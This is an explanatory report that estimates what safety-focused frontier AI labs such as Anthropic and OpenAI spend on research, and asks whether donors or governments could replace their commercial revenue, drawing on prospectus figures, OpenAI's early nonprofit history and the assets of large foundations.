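# Could philanthropic or public money replace commercial revenue for safety-focused frontier AI labs?

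## What a frontier lab costs and what would have to be replaced

A frontier lab trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some of these labs are safety-focused, meaning they say they build advanced models to make the development of such models go safely. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which relied on donations in its first years, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both now sell access to their models to individuals, software developers and large firms.

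Safety-focused labs explain their decision to sell products roughly as follows. A lab needs access to the most capable models to study their dangers or influence how the industry handles them. Building such models costs more than donors or governments will pay, so the lab sells products to fund the research. If philanthropic or public money could cover the cost, a safety-focused lab could operate without customers.

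Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October before selling shares to the public, gives this purpose on its cover as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The prospectus also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It gave outsiders their first detailed account of what a frontier lab costs.

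Sales could change the priorities of even a lab built this way. Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for research and for customers, and customers have consistently wanted more computing than the pool could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company could therefore have sold any computing time it spends on safety experiments. Releasing a model late could also lose it sales. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, reported that five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, and that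 it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised on the day the shares began trading that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's accounts show these commercial incentives, but not whether any of them has yet changed a decision about safety.

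### Where the money goes

To develop a new model, researchers first train many small or partial models to find out which data, designs and training methods work. Most of these never reach a customer. The computing capacity ("compute") used for these experiments, whether owned or rented, is the lab's research compute. The lab then uses a large block of chips for a final training run, which produces the model it will release. Running that model to answer requests, called inference, takes more chips for as long as anyone uses it. Selling it adds marketing costs and the fees that cloud companies keep when customers buy through them. Frontier labs also pay staff throughout, partly in shares.

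In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware subtracted that amount and a ceiling of $0.64 billion for free use of Claude from the compute total, leaving $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The true figure may be higher, because free use may have cost less than the ceiling and some of the cost of serving customers may not be compute.

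Anthropic's own use of Claude is a research cost, so a lab with no customers would still have an inference bill. By the company's count, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its pool of chips, and outsiders cannot separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs in these accounts.

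### The R&D bill

A donor or a government would have to cover a lab's annual R&D costs, which are research, training and staff. The costs of serving customers and selling to them would disappear if the lab had none.

Anthropic's accounts allow an estimate of the spending that would have to be replaced. Revenue plus the operating loss equals the company's total operating spending. The estimate is that total minus the cost of serving customers and minus sales, marketing and partner costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts sales, marketing and partner costs at $3.2 billion.

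| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Plus operating loss | 0.69 |
| All operating costs | 16.98 |
| Minus serving customers | 2.38 |
| Minus sales, marketing and partner fees | 3.2 |
| R&D bill for the half-year | 11.4 |
| Doubled, for a full year | about 23 |

Customers already pay nearly all of this. After the costs of serving and selling, the half-year's revenue left $10.7 billion, enough to cover 94% of the $11.4 billion, and investors covered the remaining $0.69 billion. The customer money that a donor would have to replace barely existed eighteen months ago. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 2% of its $1.16 billion of revenue after the same costs, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, so investors were paying for almost all of the research.

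Operating costs include the accounting value of shares a company gives its staff, although no cash leaves the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explained that Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives a first-half operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1,618 million. Stock-based pay therefore accounted for at most the $2.3 billion difference. Subtracting all of that lowers half-year operating costs to $9.1 billion, or about $18 billion a year.

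A charity or public agency would need closer to $23 billion than $18 billion to pay for the same staff and machines. The lower figure is closer to the cash that Anthropic's research now consumes, but a charity or agency has no shares to give. It would have to pay its researchers the difference in cash or find people willing to earn less, while rivals offered them stock in companies worth a trillion dollars or more. Only the charitable contributions would certainly drop out of the total.

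The estimate is rough in other ways. A lab without customers could do without some of the lawyers and administrators Anthropic employs. But a company that serves the public can in principle use its chips for research when demand is low, while a lab that does only research has no second use for idle chips.

Press coverage often gives a much smaller number, the cost of training a particular model, which usually covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D. It estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that R&D compute spending, and that most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If Anthropic's spending followed a similar pattern, final runs took less than half of its $5.93 billion of research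 compute, which was about half of its R&D bill. The reported "training cost" would then cover roughly a quarter of that bill at most. A donor who funded only the final run would still need someone else to pay for the research that led to it.

### A rising bill

OpenAI's reported spending suggests that Anthropic's is not unusual. Press reports put OpenAI's total spending for 2025 at about $34 billion, including about $19 billion on R&D, and its planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. The $50 billion covers serving ChatGPT's users as well as research, but it gives a sense of what a frontier lab expects to spend on compute in a year.

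Anthropic's costs have grown at a pace that few public budgets have ever matched. Adding each year's operating loss to its revenue gives the company's total operating costs, with serving and selling included:

| Anthropic | Revenue ($bn) | Operating loss ($bn) | Operating costs ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | 3.37 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 12.65 |
| January to September 2026 | 33.24 | 1.26 | 34.50 |

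The 2025 figure includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The last row gives nine-month totals from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. A very rich donor could have covered all of Anthropic's costs in 2023, but by 2025 they were more than twenty times higher. Research is a large part of the reason. Anthropic's minimum spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026.

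Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. By comparison, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in all of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

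Two items explain much of the jump. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges, which are unrelated to research, and assuming that serving and selling took the same share of revenue as in the first half (about 34%), R&D cost about $9.7 billion in the third quarter, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. That assumption is weak, because Anthropic may have bought much of the expensive compute to serve customers, in which case R&D cost less. But it is clear enough that R&D costs were rising, and $23 billion a year is best read as the cost in the first half of 2026.

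A lab also has to commit money long before it spends it. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, because data centres take time to build and capacity costs more at short notice. When the first version of the prospectus appeared, Tom's Hardware added up the compute deals it named and got $782–807 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the New York Times' tally came to as much as $807 billion. A week later Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, which included contracts signed after the end of September and was nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within twelve months.

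Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals with stated amounts would average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. The table breaks that average down by deal, dividing each amount by its term, except for SpaceXAI, where it uses the full monthly rate of about $3.1 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
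| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | $37bn | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | $32bn | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | 2026–2033 | $16bn | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | 2026–2036 | $11bn | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | 2026–2033 | $7bn | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

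These averages overstate what a research lab would need, since the capacity will also serve customers. Research, training and internal use took two-thirds of compute in early 2026. At that share they would cost about $68 billion a year, though the share may well fall as sales grow. Anthropic can also end the SpaceXAI contract, which would remove more than a third of the total. The other four deals would still cost about $66 billion a year, and the company owes most of that money whether or not it uses the machines. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined a slightly different list of seven contracts worth $630 billion and counted 70% of that value as non-cancellable.

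Suppliers and lenders accept such promises from Anthropic partly because they expect its revenue to keep growing. In one arrangement that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. Shareholders have also been willing to fund Anthropic. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding by the end of September, and its share sale of November 2026 brought in $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement to six technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A small part of the public sale went to existing shareholders. Commercial prospects thus bring in money from investors and lenders, who expect more customers, as well as from customers themselves. A funder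 who replaced only the customer revenue would leave the lab without the credit that secures its future compute.

Commercial funding is risky because a lab must buy computing capacity before it knows how much revenue it will have. Amodei has said that a lab that buys capacity for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt. A grant-funded lab would face a similar risk, because it would have to commit to machines for 2030 based on what a donor or parliament intends to give that year.

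### Three targets, three prices

How much money a funder needs depends on the lab's goal. The most expensive goal is to match the leading labs by releasing models as capable as any available at the time. This would cost at least $23 billion a year at early 2026 spending levels, and the amount changes with the leaders' spending, so a lab funded with a fixed sum would fall behind as the leaders spent more.

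A follower lab aims to stay some months behind the best models, at lower cost. Open models, which are published for anyone to run and modify, suggest how short that lag can be, because many of their developers have smaller budgets than the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. Benchmark scores can overstate a follower's abilities, so the practical lag may be longer.

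Anthropic's history gives a rough estimate of how much a lab could save by following the leaders. Anthropic's minimum research compute in the first half of 2026 was worth about $12 billion a year. A lab that spent what Anthropic had spent one year earlier would pay about $2.4 billion. A lab three months behind would still pay about $8 billion, because at fivefold growth a year, spending rises by about half every quarter. Staff would cost extra in both cases. A follower might spend less than this, since chips and methods improve and it can skip experiments whose results others have published or leaked into common practice. But its costs would rise as fast as the leaders', only later, and it would depend on the leaders to find out what works.

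The third possibility is to do safety research on large models that others have trained. The main costs are then people, inference and small experiments. Anthropic's R&D spending, excluding research compute, is between $1.2 million and $2.1 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, depending on whether one counts stock-based pay and charitable contributions. That average includes lawyers' fees and many other expenses besides salaries. Even at those rates, a team of 200 would cost $240 million to $410 million a year before compute, which is one or two per cent of the cost of matching the leaders.

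The main disagreement is over whether the cheap option is good enough. Its defenders can point out that many questions about how models behave, and how to look inside them, do not require the newest model, and that open models arrive within months. The safety-focused labs' case is that such a team has only the access to closed models that their owners allow, studies dangers only after a model exists, and has no say in how the leading labs train the next one. People who think the important risks appear first at the frontier will regard $23 billion as the relevant cost, while those who think most of the useful work can wait half a year will consider a sum fifty times smaller.

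### Five tests for a funder

A funder can have enough money and still be a poor replacement for customers, so judging a source of money takes five tests rather than size alone. Even commercial revenue does not pass all five.

Funding has sufficient scale if it covers the R&D costs of the chosen target as they grow. A single gift can be large relative to $23 billion and still last only a year.

Replacement funding would also have to last for years. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to 2036, longer than most grants or any government's term of office. A funder who can promise only next year's money pushes the lab towards short-term compute, which helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter profit of $974 million into a loss.

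A lab loses its independence through capture, when the interests of whoever pays for it come to steer it away from its stated purpose. Donors and ministers can capture a lab just as customers can. Anthropic already depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute, own shares in it, resell Claude and offer competing models. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their marketplaces. A fair comparison would weigh these commercial dependencies against the ones that philanthropic or public funding would create.

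Funders would need to act quickly because falling behind has serious consequences in this industry. When Anthropic ran short of compute, it obtained $5 billion worth of extra capacity within a quarter. A funder that needs a legislative session or a round of expert review to approve a purchase that large may have enough money but deliver it too late.

Customers also give a lab information about how its model behaves in real use, including problems the lab would rather not find. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later discovered were breaking its usage policies. It could learn this only by having customers. Even if a donor paid for all of a lab's R&D, the lab would still need another way to get this information from users.

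## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: a lab that outgrew its donors

For its first three years, OpenAI was a charity with no products. When it applied for tax-exempt status, it told the US tax authority that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Donors funded it until 2019, when the founders set up a company that could take investors' money. These years are the closest thing to a test of whether philanthropy can fund a frontier lab, and OpenAI's tax filings and the founders' emails show where the money ran short.

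### A billion pledged, $130 million received

In December 2015 the founders announced that backers had committed $1 billion, and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* lists among the backers Elon Musk, who runs Tesla; Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive; the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel; and Amazon. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote to them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) published his email in the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, after Musk had sued.

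OpenAI received only about 13% to 14% of the $1 billion pledged. The annual filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions totaling $130.5 million for 2016 to 2019. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) gives a total of $137 million in cash, with less than a third of it from Musk. YC Research, one of the named backers, gave nothing. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's own giving at $38 million, while OpenAI puts it at "less than $45M".

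Cloud companies also gave computing credits and discounts. OpenAI values these at $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google, so this help may have been worth nearly as much as the cash. Google was also the rival OpenAI's founders most wanted to counterbalance.

Measured against the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first had in mind, the fundraising succeeded. The lab's costs then outgrew the plan. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, another database of charity filings, breaks down what the lab spent:

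| OpenAI's nonprofit | Donations ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Pay ($m) | Everything else ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 15.4 | 36.1 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | – | – |

OpenAI's expenses fell sharply in 2019 only because most of its staff had moved to the new company. Before that, cloud computing had overtaken pay as its largest expense. Pay fell from 63% of spending in 2016 to 30% in 2018, when cloud computing cost $30.6 million, or 59% of the total. OpenAI spent at most $12.9 million on compute in 2017, so its compute bill more than doubled in a year and accounted for most of the $22.9 million rise in total costs. Pay fell slightly in dollar terms over the same year.

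Donations did not keep up, and the 2018 figure overstates that year's new giving. It includes $20 million that a donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its tax return. If that gift is counted in 2017, new giving fell from about $53 million that year to about $30 million in 2018. The fall may have been smaller, because at the end of 2018 OpenAI also held $15.3 million that it had received but not yet counted as income. Its assets at that point exceeded its liabilities by $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending.

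### Why the founders changed their minds

In 2017 OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2, and its researchers found that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, explained why in an update to Musk that June. In the past, a company with many chips could run many experiments at once but could not run any single experiment faster, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips together for one large experiment, and Sutskever believed that nearly all progress came from running such experiments quickly. He estimated that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

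A month later Sutskever estimated the cost. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. OpenAI's donors could have paid that. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take up to $10 billion of hardware. By his estimate, Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, already had around 100,000 processors, twenty times as many as he was asking for.

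OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The company chose them while fighting Musk in court and blacked out some passages, so they are good evidence of what people wrote but not of everything they considered.

The founders considered several ways to fund the lab. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk still intended to ask at least one other rich person for a donation. The founders also discussed merging with Cerebras, an AI chip start-up. About a week later Brockman outlined a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making both AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

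Talks on the for-profit company broke down over control. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that the others refused because they believed no individual should have absolute control of the lab. Musk stopped his payments during the negotiations, and Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash" and that it raised only about half of the $100 million it wanted for 2018, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

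In early 2018, Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, whose car business would have paid for the research. The others turned this down too, and he left the board in February. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI therefore could not rely on steady donations even before it needed more than donors could give. Musk had supplied less than a third of its cash, but he endangered the payroll when he paused his gifts while negotiating for control. Musk's side may see the pause differently, since a donor has an obvious reason to withhold money from a charity that is considering becoming a company. Either way, no contract obliged him to give, and the lab had too few other large donors to absorb the loss easily.

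### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that would take money from investors but limit what they could earn. The announcement, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

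Suppose that an investor put in $10 million during the first round. The cap on that stake would be $1 billion. Leaving aside taxes and the order in which the company paid different investors, the money would divide like this:

| What the stake would earn without a cap | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
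| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Until returns reached the cap of 100 times the original investment, investors were in the same position as ordinary shareholders, so the cap did little to weaken their interest in profit. It would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies ever built, in which case it would determine who received the returns above that limit.

Other rules were meant to protect the lab's mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees also signed a statement that the principles in OpenAI's published charter came before their returns.

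Investors accepted these terms. The first round raised over $100 million, some of it from Hoffman's charitable foundation, which had also given to the nonprofit. Microsoft then invested $1 billion, more than seven times the total cash that donors had given. Altman said the investment was in cash, not credits for Microsoft's cloud service, according to Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. But OpenAI also agreed to run its projects exclusively on that service, which made it dependent on Microsoft for computing.

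OpenAI did not yet plan to sell products. In the 2019 announcement, it wrote that it could build the most value by focusing "exclusively" on developing new technology, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. According to its later account, it had to show by 2020 that its technology could bring in revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. The lab came to depend on customers because its investors wanted evidence of future income.

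The nonprofit's control was also weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft promptly offered jobs to him and Brockman, and many of the researchers would probably have followed. Altman was back within a week, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, eventually left the company (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). A board with the legal right to overrule investors may be unable to use it if the staff and the money can go elsewhere.

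### Did donations have to fail?

OpenAI says it needed more capital than donations could supply. This could mean that the research cost more than philanthropy could pay, or only more than OpenAI's own donors would pay. Even with enough donations, the founders may also have wanted shares to offer their staff. Some evidence supports each explanation, and they lead to different conclusions about whether a better-funded charity could have kept going.

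Large donors could easily have covered OpenAI's spending in 2018. That year the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a college of computing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). His gift would have paid for nearly seven years of OpenAI at its 2018 level of spending. At about the same time, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen gave $125 million to the research institute he had founded, which would have paid for more than two years.

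The early language models were cheap by the same standard. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its entire cloud bill for the previous year, which also covered its work on Dota and robotics, was $30.6 million. GPT-3, the much larger model that followed in 2020, cost $4.6 million to train, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is little more than 1% of Schwarzman's $350 million gift. Even if the whole project, including staff and failed experiments, had cost ten times as much, it would have used about an eighth of the gift.

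In 2019, however, the founders estimated that they would have to raise far more, about $10 billion, to build AGI. Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". By their own estimate, this was an exaggeration. Vanian pointed out that United Way, a network of charities, reported raising $4.6 billion a year, so $10 billion was a little over two years of its income. But United Way divides its money among many causes, and OpenAI would have needed comparable sums for a single speculative project. Several AI experts at the time thought AGI was at least decades away.

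The $10 billion estimate also proved far too low. OpenAI reportedly spent nearly twice that on R&D in 2025 alone. A donor who had paid for the whole 2019 plan would have kept the lab independent for some years, perhaps through GPT-3 and its immediate successors. The donor would then have had to decide whether to give a much larger sum.

The donors' unwillingness to pay explains the crisis of 2017 and 2018 better than any general limit on philanthropy. The $1 billion they had promised would have covered nineteen years of spending at the 2018 rate. Most of them gave a small part of what the announcement implied, and one who had offered to make up any shortfall stopped paying during an argument about who would run the lab. But they had reasons for caution that other donors might have shared. OpenAI had few results outside games and robotics, and its costs more than quadrupled between 2016 and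 2018.

The wish to offer shares clearly played some part. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave "startup-like equity" for employees as one purpose of the new company, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that a nonprofit, which cannot take equity investors, may find it harder to attract the best researchers. But OpenAI had recruited well before it had shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that when Brockman approached ten leading researchers about joining the new lab, nine accepted, at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid. The lab also paid at least some staff well; ProPublica lists $1.9 million for Sutskever in 2016. Keeping such people would have become harder as rivals' offers rose, and Sutskever wanted to grow from 55 employees to 200 by 2020. Still, the pay bill was steady while the compute bill rose sharply, so shares for staff look like a supporting reason for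 the change.

The evidence suggests that donations could have sustained OpenAI in 2018, but would probably have fallen short later at the frontier. A few richer or more committed donors could have paid for the research OpenAI was then doing. Keeping it near the lead would have required them to give many times more, with no prospect of getting any of the money back. Hoffman's foundation, by contrast, could hope to recover its investment and give it away again. OpenAI's main donors were mostly people and companies from the technology industry, so the episode is weak evidence about what a government would have paid.

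### The end of the cap and Musk's lawsuit

The capped-profit structure lasted until 2025. In December 2024, as OpenAI sought ever larger sums, it said that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut a planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

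The restructuring of October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and received a stake of about 26%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued that stake at roughly $130 billion. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have owned everything above the investors' caps. It now owns a fixed share of the company's value, with a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. The foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but possibly much worse off if OpenAI achieves the extreme success for which the founders designed the cap.

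Musk asked a federal court to undo this restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning OpenAI had taken his gifts for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves.

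On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk said he would appeal, and the judge suggested that would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

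The court therefore ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time. It did not decide what the donors had intended, including whether Musk had given on condition that the lab remain a nonprofit, or whether their intentions bound OpenAI. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which put the cut-off dates at August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. A donor who objects to a lab's change of direction may lose the right to challenge it long before its full effects appear. OpenAI adopted the capped-profit structure in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made it a large business.

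OpenAI's change of course has also affected other nonprofit labs. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, a small nonprofit that publishes open models and research, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that when she seeks money from foundations, they ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" She had turned down a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million, more than thirty times EleutherAI's annual budget, if the lab gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models.

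## The OpenAI Foundation and other fortunes that could pay

The OpenAI Foundation, whose donors could not keep up with its bills in 2018, is now the richest charity in the United States because of the shares it received when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its next tax filing valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $14 million at the start of that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

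The foundation's stake of about 26% in OpenAI makes up $140.2 billion of the $167 billion. The other $26.8 billion is the estimated value of its rights to further shares, which depend on OpenAI's valuation, so a cautious funder might leave it out. The total has almost certainly risen since, because investors priced OpenAI higher during 2026. Even the year-end figure is seven times the $23 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on R&D in early 2026.

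### What the foundation pays for

The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of that was a $40.5 million round of grants to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the round "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Comparing the $41 million with $167 billion is a little unfair, since the foundation held its new shares for only two months of 2025.

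The foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion of grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). But $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

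The money goes to disease research, the effects of AI on jobs, community organisations and what the foundation calls AI resilience. AI resilience covers children's use of AI, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. For model safety, Taylor listed independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. In October 2025, the foundation announced a larger commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but it set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

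None of these programmes would pay for a rival lab. The foundation's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough that its board could argue for funding one. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. But the foundation's safety programme supports people who test and study models, the cheapest of the three targets a funder could choose.

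The OpenAI Foundation's past spending on AI safety was very small. In 2024 it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling systems more capable than people. Together, these grants would have paid for less than an hour of Anthropic's R&D in early 2026.

### Other large fortunes

Several other fortunes could in principle pay for a lab, including those of two long-established foundations, Gates and Lilly. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have their own foundation, Good Ventures, and also formed the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Eric Schmidt,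 who used to run Google, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also fund science on a large scale.

The newest money comes from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a wholly owned company called the Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms and reports estimates of each part's value.

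The table uses Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share. Dashes mark missing figures, not zeros.

| Source of money | Assets or pledged shares | Annual giving | AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn (end of 2025) | $41m (2025) | $1.95m (2024) |
| Gates Foundation | About $77bn (end of 2024) | About $8bn (2024) | – |
| Lilly Endowment | Less than $167bn (end of 2025) | – | – |
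| Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving | – | About $0.7bn (average since 2014) | Part of that average |
| Schmidt philanthropies | – | – | $10m programme (2025) |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Facebook shares worth $45bn when pledged (2015) | – | – |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112bn pledged (November 2026) | Timing undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's staff | About $20bn pledged (November 2026) | – | Each donor decides |
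| Anthropic's match for staff | About $46bn (November 2026) | – | Each donor decides |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70bn (November 2026) | No timetable | – |

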